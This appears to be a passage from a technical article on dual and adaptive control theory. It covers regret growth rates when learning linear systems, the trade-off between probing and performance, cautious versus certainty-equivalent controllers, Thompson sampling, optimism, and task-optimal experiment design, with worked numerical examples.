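The main exception is a cost of x² alone, because the undetectable changes then don't affect the best gain. Ziemann and Sandberg cite a related 1986 result by Michel Gevers and Lennart Ljung, who found that the best experiment for designing a controller that minimises the variance of the output is to run that controller.

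### How prior knowledge changes the rate

An engineer often has partial knowledge of A and B. In *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024) study systems in which a few unknown numbers determine both matrices. They prove that regret grows no faster than the square of log T if both the initial controller and the optimal one already produce data that determine those numbers.

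Suppose the room model has one unknown number, and each unit increase in it changes a by α and b by β. Under u = −k·x, the number can be learned from the data unless α − k·β is zero. When the heat capacity is unknown, as in the earlier example, the number is 1/m, with α = −0.2 and β = 1. Then α − k·β is −0.2 − k, which is never zero for a positive gain, so the heat capacity can be learned.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea in simulation on a pole balanced on a cart. The two matrices have 20 entries, but knowing their structure left only five unknown numbers. The agent's regret then grew logarithmically without probing. When they added a sixth unknown that routine data did not determine, the agent had to probe and its regret grew like √T, though more slowly than with all 20 entries unknown.

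An agent with wrong prior knowledge eventually does worse than one with none. If the assumed structure can't represent the true system, the estimates never become correct, and the agent incurs a fixed loss at every step. In the simulations, agents with a slightly wrong structure started well ahead of one that learned everything from scratch, but in most cases fell behind as the run got longer.

Outside information can also replace probing. Akbari and colleagues consider an agent that knows neither matrix but periodically receives a hint about one of them, and prove that its regret grows no faster than the square of log T. The hints must improve quickly, though. In a simplified version, the error in the supplied estimate of B shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is elapsed time, while ordinary averaging shrinks an error only in proportion to 1/√t.

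### A classification of regret

Each of these results covers one kind of ignorance. Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, gives a single rule for a much wider range of problems, in which the designer supplies a family of linear models and the agent sees only noisy sensor readings. The rule determines how fast regret must grow on the worst model in the family, even under the best possible policy.

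For each pair of models, Liu compares three quantities (with some letters changed here to avoid confusion):

- g is the squared difference between their optimal controllers.
- d is the squared difference between the statistics of their prediction errors when both systems run under the first model's optimal controller. It measures what the agent learns without probing.
- q is the squared difference between their responses to inputs. It measures what a probe would reveal.

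The information available for telling the two models apart is

I = d + g·q.

The factor g reflects how much performance loss the agent can accept from probing. The agent loses about g per step when it uses the wrong model's controller, so it can lose about that much to probing without making matters worse.

If I shrinks much faster than g as two models become more similar, the agent has little information about a difference that still matters. Liu measures this with an exponent ρ, the smallest number, at least 1, for which I is always at least some constant times g^ρ. (Only pairs with similar responses to inputs matter, because a few strong pulses separate the others.)

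The growth rate follows from a short calculation. Over T steps, the agent collects about T·g^ρ units of information about the hardest pairs. It can't separate them if this is below 1, which happens when g is below T^(−1/ρ). Using the wrong controller for T steps then costs about T·g, or T^(1−1/ρ). When ρ = 1 this formula gives a constant, but a more careful argument gives log T. Altogether there are four cases:

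| Growth of regret | Condition |
|---|---|
| Bounded | All models have the same optimal controller |
| log T | ρ = 1 |
| T^(1−1/ρ) | ρ is greater than 1 |
| Proportional to T | Two models have different optimal controllers, but d and q are both zero |

Suppose the room has a noisy thermometer, a is known to be 0.9, and b could be anything from −1 to 1. At b = 0 the best action is zero, so d is zero and only probes provide information. Both g and q are then proportional to the square of the other model's b, so I is proportional to g². This gives ρ = 2, and regret grows like √T, the rate Cassel and colleagues found with a perfect sensor. If the agent knows that b is between 0.5 and 1, the unit is always in use, ρ is 1, and regret grows like log T.

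### Liu's examples

Regret stays bounded when the agent doesn't need the unknown parameter to choose the best action. In Liu's example, the state follows x(t+1) = u(t) + w(t), and only the sizes of the system noise and the sensor noise are unknown. The best action is zero whatever those sizes are.

An agent may need to learn only part of a parameter. In another example, an unknown coefficient θ affects a measured quantity only through its variance, which is 1 + θ². Sensor readings reveal θ² but never the sign of θ. The best action also depends only on θ², so the agent does not need the sign, and regret grows like log T.

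A third example has growth like T^(1/3), which is 100 over a million steps, compared with 1,000 for √T. A random quantity z takes a new value at every step and affects a second quantity r:

r(t+1) = a·z(t) + b·u(t) + w(t).

The agent has noisy sensors for z and r, and both a (close to 0) and b (close to 1) are unknown. Its best action is proportional to its reading of z. With perfect sensors, the agent would learn only one combination of a and b, as in the room under steady feedback. With noisy sensors, it also reacts to errors in its reading of z. Those reactions affect r only through b, so they work like a small probe that doesn't require the agent to depart from its best action.

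As a approaches zero, the best action does too, so it gradually stops serving as a probe. For example, a model with a = 0.08 and b = 1 is hard to distinguish from one with a = 0.0832 and b = 1.08. Under the first model's best controller, the covariance of the z and r readings is exactly the same in both cases, and the variance of the r readings differs by only 0.00026 out of about 2. The agent would need, by a rough calculation, more than 100 million steps for that difference to reach one standard error.

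In the last example, regret grows in proportion to T. A building has a front room with a noisy thermometer and a back room without one. The front room's temperature difference z varies at random from step to step, and a fraction θ of it spills into the back room one step later. The unit acts only on the back room, whose temperature difference h follows

h(t+1) = θ·z(t) + u(t) + w(t).

All noise has variance 1, and the cost is z² + h² + u². Half of the variance in the thermometer's reading y comes from sensor noise, so the best estimate of z is y/2, and the expected spill is θ·y/2. Because the cost function weights action and temperature differences equally, the best action, u = −θ·y/4, cancels half of the expected spill.

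The agent cannot learn θ. Nothing that happens in the back room affects the thermometer, so neither its routine readings nor its response to any probe depends on θ. If θ could be anywhere between 0 and 1, the safest guess is 0.5. If θ is actually 0 or 1, this guess adds 1/16 to the loss at each step, or 625 over 10,000 steps, and the agent can never reduce this excess.

The example depends on the agent not observing its costs. A thermometer in the back room would reveal θ, and so would regular complaints from someone who works there. Liu proves that regret never grows faster than √T when the cost depends only on sensor readings and actions. Safety limits can also make regret grow in proportion to T if they rule out every action that would reveal the parameter.

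### How far the results apply

Liu's result comes from a preprint dated 1 November 2026, so it deserves more caution than the older results. It assumes Gaussian noise, matrices that depend on the unknown parameters in a known, linear way, and sensor noise that never falls below a known positive level. The last assumption excludes the perfect sensors assumed by Cassel and colleagues and by Jedra and Proutiere, so Liu's classification doesn't replace their results.

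Liu also describes a procedure that determines the growth rate exactly before the agent collects any data, if the designer specifies the family in exact numbers such as fractions. But it uses quantifier elimination, an algebraic method that becomes very slow as the number of variables grows, so it may be impractical for large systems.

Most of the algorithms, including those of Cassel, Jedra, Lee, Akbari and their co-authors, need a controller that is known in advance to keep the system stable. Liu's policy doesn't need one. It sends a strong pulse through each input, chooses a controller based on the response, and starts again with stronger pulses if the readings grow too large. In theory this adds at most a multiple of log T to the regret, but a pulse strong enough to stand out from the noise could damage the equipment.

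The growth rates also depend on the parameters staying fixed. If a parameter keeps drifting, the estimation error never falls to zero, so regret grows in proportion to T even when the parameter can be learned from routine data.

In a linear system, a hundred probes of size 0.1 reveal as much about b as one probe of size 1 and reduce performance by the same amount, so the agent can spread its probing thinly over the whole run. Tyre grip can't be learned this way, because a thousand gentle taps on the brakes don't reveal what one hard stop does.

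Finally, the rates apply only when small errors cause very little loss. This fails for an agent that keeps a safety margin in proportion to its uncertainty, such as a driver who leaves a longer gap when unsure of the grip. The extra loss is proportional to the error instead of its square. With all constants again set to one, the total loss from passive learning is about 2√T, or 200 over 10,000 steps. With probing, it is T·s² + √T/s, which is at best about 1.9·T^(2/3), or 880.

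## Probing while the task is under way

An agent that needs to probe must decide when and how strongly to probe, usually while continuing its task. In dual control, the agent makes both decisions in one calculation, by planning over its own future beliefs as well as the system's future states.

### Planning over beliefs

Suppose the physical state is x, the agent's belief about the parameters is β, and n steps remain. If each step costs the square of the next state, the lowest expected total cost satisfies the *Bellman equation*

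J(n, x, β) = minimum over u of E[x′² + J(n − 1, x′, β′)],

where x′ is the next state and β′ is the belief after the agent has applied Bayes' rule to it. With no steps left, J is zero, so a planner can work backwards from the end of the task.

The equation accounts for the value of information through the updated belief β′. Suppose a larger action raises the expected x′² by 0.1 but lowers the expected cost of all later steps by 0.5, because the agent will know more by then. The larger action is then the better choice under the equation. A planner that kept the old belief β in the last term would leave out this benefit and so have no reason to probe.

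The belief also replaces the record of past data. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) reduces a record that grows at every step to two numbers, the mean μ and variance V of a Gaussian belief. If the unknown parameter is the input gain b, an action u changes the variance to

V′ = V·σ² / (σ² + V·u²).

Before it acts, the agent can calculate V′, the variance that will remain afterwards. If V, the current variance, is 4 and the noise has variance 1, an action of size 2 reduces the variance to 0.24. The mean μ moves by a random amount with variance V − V′, so μ² + V stays the same on average. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) prove this for any number of parameters and any action in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*. A larger action lets the estimate move further towards the truth, although the agent can't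 predict the direction of the move.

The equation is hard to solve. A programmer could divide the range of each number into 100 values and solve for every combination. With one state and an unknown b, the numbers are x, μ and V, so there are a million combinations. If a is unknown too, the belief needs two means, two variances and a covariance, and the total rises to a trillion. For the drone with 12 states and 192 unknown entries, the state and a general Gaussian belief together require 18,732 numbers.

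Researchers have solved some small cases numerically. Åström and Helmersson computed the dual controller for a system with one state and one unknown constant in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986). In *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Klenske and Hennig showed that the expected cost has no closed form even with two steps left and only b unknown, so they estimated it by sampling.

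Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson replace the Gaussian noise with discrete noise that has the same mean and variance. They prove that repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to this modified problem converges to the right answer, even when actions and costs have no upper limit. They do not show how close the resulting policy comes to the best one for Gaussian noise.

### An unknown sign

A small example separates dual control from its simpler rivals. Suppose

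x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t),

with no noise. The state starts at 1, b is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and each step costs the square of the new state.

A *cautious* controller takes its uncertainty into account but ignores what it could learn. Its expected cost for the next step is

E[(1 + b·u)²] = 1 + u²,

which is smallest at u = 0. Since that action reveals nothing, the controller faces the same calculation at the next step, chooses 0 again, and pays 1 at every step for ever.

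A certainty-equivalent controller needs a single estimate of b. If it uses the average, which is zero, it treats the actuator as having no effect. If it guesses +1 instead, it applies an input of −1, and the state becomes either 0 or 2. The average cost of that step is 2. The outcome also reveals the sign of b, although the input wasn't chosen for that purpose, so later steps have zero cost.

A dual controller applies a small probe e. The state becomes 1 + e or 1 − e, which reveals the sign and gives an average loss of 1 + e². The next action brings the state to exactly zero.

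| Controller | First action | Expected cost of first step | Cost of each later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Certainty-equivalent, after a guess | −1 or +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dual, with e = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0 |

Without noise, any nonzero probe is enough to reveal the parameter, and a smaller one always sacrifices less immediate performance, so there is no best probe. The benefit of probing also depends on the time left. Klenske and Hennig point out that every optimal controller ends with a cautious step, because at the last step the agent has no later decision to improve.

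### How noise affects the size of the probe

Noise makes very small probes a poor choice. Suppose each step now includes noise with standard deviation σ, and the state changes by Δ after an action u. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that b is +1 by exp(2·u·Δ/σ²). This moves the log odds towards the truth by an average of 2·u²/σ², so doubling the size of the probe makes learning four times as fast.

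With σ = 0.1, an agent that simply picks the more probable sign would have these chances of error:

| Probe size | Chance of error after one probe | Probes needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 542 |
| 0.03 | 38% | 61 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 1 |

The total squared probe is between 0.05 and 0.09 in every row, so the probes themselves add about the same amount to the total cost. The total differs because the agent takes longer to learn the sign in some rows than in others. Until it does, the state stays about 1 away from its target, or drifts further, and each step adds at least 1 to the cost on average.

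A planner can weigh the two costs against each other. With two steps left, a rough calculation gives a best first probe of about 0.25 in either direction. The expected total cost is then 1.10, compared with 2.03 if the agent never uses the actuator.

### The turn-off effect

The cautious controller in this example is stuck because its average estimate of b is exactly zero. A milder form of the problem occurs with other estimates. For the system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), with a known and a cost of x² + r·u², Klenske and Hennig give the cautious action for the next step as

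u = −a·μ·x / (r + μ² + V).

The certainty-equivalent action is the same without V. Take a = 1, x = 1, r = 0, μ = 0.5, V = 4 and noise of variance 1:

| Controller | Action | Expected x² at the next step, before noise | Variance of the belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | −2 | 16 | 0.24 |
| Cautious | −0.12 | 0.94 | 3.79 |
| No action | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The certainty-equivalence controller takes a large, risky action and learns a lot. The cautious controller does little better than doing nothing, and it learns very little. It will still learn b slowly if b is constant, but it may not if b drifts. In this example, its action can never reduce the variance by more than 0.25 per step, so if drift adds 0.3 per step, the controller becomes less certain, acts more weakly, and learns even less. Control theorists call this the *turn-off effect*, a name Björn Wittenmark used as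 early as 1971 in *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. Control can resume when a disturbance pushes x far enough from the target to prompt a stronger action.

*Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), lecture material from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, warns that the effect usually appears when b or the control signal is small. It recommends cautious control for constant or nearly constant parameters and advises against it for systems that vary more generally. In *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Cervin (1998) used a neural network to approximate the dual controller for a system with time-varying gain, and found that this approximation did much better than both the cautious and certainty-equivalent controllers.

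### A planner that adjusts its own probes

*Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration* (Wang, Colin and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step problem whose solution is a short formula. An operator chooses an input u for a plant whose loss is u² + 2θ·u + 2θ². The best input is −θ, but θ is unknown. The only measurement is θ·u plus noise of variance 1, so an input of zero reveals nothing about θ.

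If the belief about θ has mean μ and variance V, the first of the two inputs should minimise

u² + 2·μ·u + V/(1 + V·u²).

The first two terms are smallest at the certainty-equivalent input, −μ. The last term is the uncertainty that will remain at the second step, and it falls as the input gets larger in either direction. With V = 2, the formula gives:

| Mean μ | Certainty-equivalent input | Best first input |
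|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.71 or 0.71 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.76 |
| 5 | −5 | −5.01 |

In the last row, the input the task needs is already so informative that the planner adds almost nothing to it. The planner also stops probing when it has little to learn. If μ is 0 and V is 1 or less, the best input is 0, because the benefit of knowing θ better in the one step that remains would not make up for the loss from probing.

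For longer tasks the formula is no longer exact, but an operator can reapply it at every step as if only two steps were left. Most other practical methods leave out more of the Bellman equation than this one does.

### Adding random noise

The simplest method adds random noise to the certainty-equivalent action and reduces the noise over time. It doesn't require predicting what the agent will learn, and it works in the unknown-sign example, where a random probe reveals the sign just as well as a planned probe of the same size.

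However, plain noise does not depend on what the agent already knows. In the problem from Wang, Colin and colleagues, adding 0.71 or −0.71 at random is exactly right when μ is 0. When μ is 5, the same noise adds 0.5 to the expected loss and slightly raises the average remaining uncertainty, from 0.039 to 0.042, because moving the input from −5 to −4.29 loses more information than moving it to −5.71 gains.

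Noise that fades on a fixed schedule can also leave the agent slow to detect later changes. If the noise variance at step t is 1/√t, the variance is only 0.001 after a million steps. If an actuator that the task rarely uses failed at that point, the agent would take a long time to notice.

A controller can instead make the noise depend on the data. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) models control as a game against an adversary who chooses both the unknown parameters and the disturbances. The controller knows A but not B, and has a single input. Rantzer derives an explicit optimal policy that adds a random term while the data are insufficient, then switches to plain certainty equivalence. Randomness plausibly helps because an adversary could choose disturbances that hide the effect of a predictable probe.

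### Optimistic estimates

Another family of methods changes the estimate instead of the action. The agent considers the parameter values that fit the data reasonably well, picks the one that would allow the lowest cost, and acts as if that value were true. Researchers call this *optimism in the face of uncertainty*.

The shop with the wrong demand curve shows why optimism works. Each self-confirming wrong demand line correctly predicted revenue at the price the owner charged. Since no price could earn more than 25 a day, none of those lines predicted a maximum above 25. The true line predicts a maximum of exactly 25 and always fits the data, so an optimistic owner prefers it to any of the self-confirming wrong lines. If some other line predicts 30 at some price, the owner tries that price, earns less than 30, and soon has the data to reject the line.

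In 1982, P. R. Kumar and Becker introduced a method for controlled Markov chains that biases the usual statistical estimate by giving a small bonus to parameters with low achievable cost. Campi and Kumar applied this method to linear systems with quadratic costs in 1998. In 2011, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári used a confidence set, a region that contains the true parameters with high probability, and proved that regret over T time steps grows at close to √T.

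Those early regret bounds held only for a limited class of systems. In *Optimism-Based Adaptive Regulation of Linear-Quadratic Systems*, Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2017) extended the bounds to any linear system that some feedback can stabilise, and to noise that takes extreme values more often than Gaussian noise does. Their regulator still needs a stable starting point. They suggest the agent can reach one by first trying random feedback gains.

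An optimistic controller avoids the turn-off effect. In the room with a = 0.9 and a cost of x² + u², suppose the data are consistent with any b from −0.2 to 0.2. A certainty-equivalent controller that estimates b as zero leaves the unit off. An optimistic controller uses b = 0.2 or −0.2, because a stronger unit would allow a lower cost, and applies a gain of about 0.55 with the matching sign. This action produces the data needed to test the assumed value of b.

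The weakness of optimism is that the agent never compares the value of information with the control cost of obtaining it. In the unknown-sign example, the achievable cost is the same for either sign, so the agent picks one and takes a full-sized action. Its expected cost is 2, whereas a small probe would have reduced it to just over 1. With a very weak actuator, such as b = 0.016, an optimistic agent can incur far more cost learning the sign than it saves by knowing it.

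According to *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, the search for the most favourable parameters is also computationally intractable, because it requires solving many optimisation problems in which a local search can stop at the wrong answer.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* avoids this search by drawing parameters at random from the agent's current belief. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems*, explain it with a set of biased dice, where the number rolled is the reward:

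1. Start with a probability distribution for the reward of each die.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Roll the die with the highest value drawn.
4. Update that die's distribution and repeat from step 2.

A die that the player knows little about has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest and the player rolls it. As the distributions narrow, the player settles on the best die. In control, the agent draws a complete set of parameters, applies the best controller for those parameters, and updates its belief.

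Zheng and colleagues sample controllers directly because they assume almost no prior knowledge of the system. Their agent keeps each controller for a whole segment of the run, since frequent switching can make the system oscillate and takes more computation. They prove that one part of the regret shrinks exponentially, but another part remains because the agent can choose only from a limited family of controllers.

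A single draw of b close to zero can cause a very large control error. Suppose the belief about b is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the controller minimises x² alone. About 8 per cent of draws fall within 0.1 of zero, and each leads to an action at least ten times as large as the state. If b is really 1, such an action moves the state from 1 to a value of magnitude 9 or more. Designers can reduce the risk by rejecting draws near zero or penalising large actions.

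Thompson sampling and optimism also share a weakness in that they choose only actions that would be best if some particular model were true. In the earlier game with two boxes, a player who samples or assumes a location never pays to read the label. If the prize moves at random before every round, both methods earn an average of 5 per round, while a dual controller would read the label and earn 9.

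### Approximating the Bellman equation

A different approach keeps the Bellman equation and simplifies the future. Edison Tse and Yaakov Bar-Shalom developed such a method in 1973, which Klenske and Hennig later adapted to modern regression models. To evaluate a possible action, the controller:

1. plans the rest of the task as if its average estimates were correct;
2. works out how its uncertainty would change along that plan, and how much small deviations would cost; and
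3. adds up the total expected cost.

It repeats this for different first actions, plays the cheapest one, and starts again at the next step.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the total cost into three parts. The first is the cost if the estimates are correct. The second is a caution term, which grows with the action because a large input through an uncertain gain makes the next state hard to predict. The third is a probing term, which shrinks as the action grows because a larger action gives the controller more information for later decisions. Caution outweighs probing in one of their examples. An action of 2.53 minimises the first part alone, but the controller chooses 1.33 when it includes all three parts. The true optimum is 1.63.

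They tested the method on a two-step task in which x(k+1) = 0.7·x(k) + b·u(k) + 3.5 + noise, with x starting at zero. The controllers had to keep x near zero despite the constant push of 3.5. The belief about b was Gaussian with variance 0.5, and the two cases below differ only in its mean. Each average covers 10,000 simulated runs.

| Controller | First action, mean −0.5 | Average cost, mean −0.5 | First action, mean 0 | Average cost, mean 0 |
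|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 5.30 | 17.18 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Cautious | 2.69 | 12.53 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Approximate dual | 2.00 | 12.65 | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| Best possible | 2.46 | 12.50 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

When the mean is 0, the first two controllers do nothing at the first step and learn nothing about b. The dual controller probes and cuts the cost by 22 per cent. When the mean is −0.5, the ordinary control action already reveals b, and the cautious controller does slightly better than the dual one. The same was true in the other five cases.

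Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, tested a faster version over ten periods. The output in each period was very nearly 0.1·u + 1 plus noise, but the controllers had to estimate the coefficients from five earlier observations and whatever they learned along the way. The target was zero for nine periods and then jumped to a final value. These are average costs over 100 runs:

| Final target | Coefficients known | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | Approximate dual |
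|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 17.4 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 32.0 | 46.5 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 54 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 |

With a final target of 1,000, the cautious controller's loss is 14 times the dual controller's. Early probes add little to the loss in this task compared with an error in the last period, when the controller needs an accurate estimate of the gain. With a final target of zero, the controller never needs an accurate estimate, so probing brings no benefit.

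Norman also found a case in which probing did harm. He changed the system so that the whole of each period's state carried over to the next, set the true gain to 1, and used a final target of 10. The average cost was 15.1 for the cautious controller and 19.0 for the dual one, and the cautious controller also did better in two repetitions of the experiment. A dual controller has to choose the size of its probe using the same estimate that the probe is meant to correct, and in one run the initial estimate of the gain was only 0.157. The controller chose a probe of −8.1, which would have moved the state by about −1.3 if the estimate had been right. The probe actually moved the state by −8.1, and the controller had to spend the next period undoing this. The cost of that run was 47.7, compared with 12.4 for the cautious controller.

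### Predictive control with an information term

*Predictive control* plans several steps ahead with a model, carries out the first action, and then plans again. Ali Mesbah's 2018 survey of dual control in this setting distinguishes implicit methods, which approximate the Bellman equation, from explicit methods, which add probing to an ordinary controller.

Explicit methods are usually easier to build. *Adaptive dual control* (2002) describes the standard approach, which adds a term for the quality of the parameter estimates to the cost. The term has to depend on the action the agent is about to choose, or it would not affect the choice. One version minimises

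E[x′²] − λ·½·log(1 + V·u²/σ²),

where the logarithm measures the information the agent expects to gain about b, and λ is a weight that the designer chooses.

The result depends heavily on λ. Suppose x = 1, the average estimate of b is 0, and V and σ² are both 1. If λ is 2 or less, the agent never probes. If λ is 4, it plays an action of size 1, and if λ is 10, an action of size 2. The agent plays the same action on the last step as on the first, even though information is no longer useful by then. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) similarly criticizes such weights for giving no principled way to decide when to explore.

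An information term can also reward the agent for learning things the task doesn't require. A robot that only has to hold a box could score well by shaking it to find out exactly how its weight is distributed.

Several recent methods avoid the fixed weight. The gatekeeper framework allows exploration only when the planner can verify that it is safe, useful and within a cost limit. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) likewise limits the total predicted cost of exploration. Its method measures uncertainty by the width of the set of parameters not yet ruled out, and searches for actions that will narrow this set.

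*Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) separates the task from the probing. The controller first plans a path for the task and surrounds it with a tube of acceptable states. It then chooses the most informative action sequence that stays within the tube. A designer can measure information in several ways, including Fisher information and the predicted variance of the estimates. The designer must still choose the tube's width, which limits the probing, but this choice has a clear physical meaning.

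In some problems, the cost function provides the right weight for probing. *Auto-Optimization with Active Learning in Uncertain Environment* (2025) considers an agent that must find and hold a system's best operating point. Suppose the agent's belief about the best setting has mean 10 and variance 4. The expected squared distance from a setting of 9 is then 1 + 4, where the 1 is the squared distance from the current estimate and the 4 is the uncertainty about the true value. The planner sums both parts over the predicted steps, so it measures the benefit of reducing the variance in the same units as the benefit of moving closer to the estimated best setting.

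All of these planners have to predict their future beliefs before they have the data. Palafox and colleagues base their cost function on *directed information*, which measures what each observation adds to the history up to that point. They prove that the more common measure, mutual information, is a special case, so a designer can use the same cost function with different models and ways of updating beliefs.

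### When simple noise is good enough

Planned probes may not be worth the work they take, since simpler random exploration can also achieve low regret. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* proves that certainty equivalence achieves regret of nearly √T if the agent randomly perturbs its estimates or uses Thompson sampling. That is close to the best possible rate when the agent knows neither A nor B. Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm also comes close to this rate, just by adding noise to the certainty-equivalent action.

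This works because small errors add little regret and, in a linear system, the agent can spread its probing over the whole run. So planning can do little more to reduce the long-run growth rate of regret when the parameters are fixed, the system is linear and the cost is quadratic.

The growth rate of regret is much less informative for a short task. Regrets of 10·√T and √T grow at the same rate, but the first is ten times as large. Norman's controllers ran for ten periods, and most of the cost depended on the last one. But neither his experiments nor Bar-Shalom and Tse's establish whether planning is better than noise, because none of them included a controller with added noise.

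Wang, Colin and colleagues applied their two-step formula repeatedly over ten steps and compared its regret with that of certainty equivalence, fading noise, a single early probe, Thompson sampling and a form of optimism. They used twelve settings, drawing 500 values of θ and simulating 500 noise sequences for each value. They call the formula's results encouraging but warn that no approximate method will always perform best over longer horizons.

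Planned probes have a clearer advantage when small probes reveal nothing, as with tyre grip. A planner that looks far enough ahead can choose to brake hard once on an empty stretch of road, before the first bend where grip matters.

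## Experiments run before the task

A driver who tests the brakes on an empty road experiments first and uses the result later. Many agents can separate these two steps completely. An engineer can test a machine before production starts, and a robot can handle an object before having to place it. When the steps are separate, poor performance during the experiment carries no penalty, and the only limits are how long the agent may experiment and how strongly it may act.

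Experimenting first can be a reasonable plan even when losses during the experiment count. With all constants again set to one, suppose the agent uses probes of variance 1 for n steps and then acts on its estimate for about T steps. The probes add n to the total loss and the remaining error adds T/n, so the total is smallest at n = √T, where it equals 2√T. For T = 10,000, the agent experiments for 100 steps and loses 200 in total, the same as with weak probes spread over the whole run. If losses during the experiment don't count and it lasts 1,000 steps, the agent loses only about 10 afterwards.

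### Choosing the most informative inputs

*Optimal experiment design* is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose informative inputs. It usually starts from the Cramér–Rao bound, under which the covariance matrix of an unbiased estimate can't be smaller than the inverse of the total Fisher information matrix. The diagonal of that inverse gives the smallest possible squared error for each parameter. An *A-optimal* design minimises the sum of the diagonal, and another common design minimises the largest error in any direction.

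Both designs treat equal errors in different parameters as equally bad, which is rarely true of the task. Suppose a building has an office and a storeroom, each with its own heating and cooling unit. The agent knows that a = 0.9 in both rooms but doesn't know the input gains, which are 0.09 in the office and 0.9 in the storeroom. The noise has variance 1, and the cost is the sum of the two squared temperature differences.

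If the estimate of b is off by a small amount e, the certainty-equivalent controller leaves about a·e/b of each temperature difference uncorrected. That is 10·e in the office and e in the storeroom, so the same error costs about 100·e² per step in the office and e² in the storeroom. Now let the agent spend a total squared input of 10,000 on experiments:

| Squared input, office and storeroom | Sum of squared errors in the gains | Extra cost per step |
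|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 (A-optimal) | 0.0004 | 0.020 |
| 9,091 and 909 (weighted by the task) | 0.0012 | 0.012 |

The best split gives each room input in proportion to the square root of its weight, so the office gets ten times as much as the storeroom. The estimates are three times worse by the A-optimal measure, but the controller loses 40 per cent less. If nobody cared about the storeroom's temperature, all the input should go to the office, but the A-optimal design would still give half to the storeroom.

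The best experiment often depends on the parameters it is supposed to reveal. For example, an engineer learns the most about a beam's stiffness by shaking it near its natural frequency, which depends on that stiffness. The engineer can choose an experiment that works fairly well for all plausible values, or start with a rough experiment and redesign it as the estimates improve.

### Task-optimal exploration

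*Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) takes the second approach. Its agent runs a linear system for T steps under a limit on its average squared input, then chooses a controller. The paper measures the agent's performance only by the controller's extra cost.

Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of that extra cost with respect to errors in the parameters, and let Γ be the average matrix of squares and products of the states and inputs. (In larger systems, Γ repeats once for each state.) The expected extra cost is then roughly

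σ²·tr(H·Γ⁻¹) / (2T),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Γ⁻¹ describes how large the errors in the estimates are, and H how much they matter. In the building, the formula reduces to the weighted sum in the last column of the table. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor, once T is large enough.

They also prove that certainty equivalence is essentially the best way to choose the controller from the data. Certainty equivalence ignores what an action will reveal, which is usually a weakness, but it doesn't matter here because the agent has finished learning by the time it chooses the controller.

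Their algorithm, TOPLE, works as follows:

1. Apply random inputs for a first phase.
2. Estimate A and B by least squares.
3. Treat the estimates as correct, and compute the inputs that minimise tr(H·Γ⁻¹) within the budget.
4. Apply those inputs for twice as many steps as in the last phase, and go back to step 2.

TOPLE considers only periodic inputs, which makes the third step tractable. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that this restriction worsens performance very little. Their guarantee requires a stable system and a cost that changes smoothly with the parameters.

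In one example, the first state keeps a fraction ρ of its value from step to step, while the other states retain nothing. The first state is easy to excite, so the standard designs put most of their effort into the others. But control errors in the first state do more harm because they persist, so the task requires putting most of the effort there. With ten states and ρ = 0.99, the formulas give a loss about twice TOPLE's for the A-optimal design and 11 times TOPLE's for the design that minimises the largest error, ignoring constant factors. In a second example, all states behave alike but the cost function penalises one of them more heavily. TOPLE's advantage over both standard designs then grows in proportion to the number of states. Simulations of 60,000 steps showed the same patterns, even though the standard designs used the true parameters and TOPLE used estimates.

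An agent that performs well while learning is a poor experimenter by this standard. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that an agent with regret of at most R learns a controller whose extra cost per step is at least about 1/R. With regret of √T, this bound is 0.001 after a million steps, compared with 0.000001 for a dedicated experiment, again ignoring constants. As the agent's actions approach the optimal rule, the effects of A and B can no longer be told apart.

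### Exploring before anyone has set a task

An agent that doesn't know its future task can't calculate H. OPAX, the method in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023), explores to learn the whole system. It rewards the agent for visiting states where its model is uncertain for lack of data. It plans optimistically, using whichever plausible model predicts the most informative trajectory. The paper proves that the model converges for a broad class of nonlinear systems. In simulations with between 2 and 58 state dimensions, the learned models were good enough to plan new tasks without further data. However, the agent may spend much of its time learning things that no later task requires.

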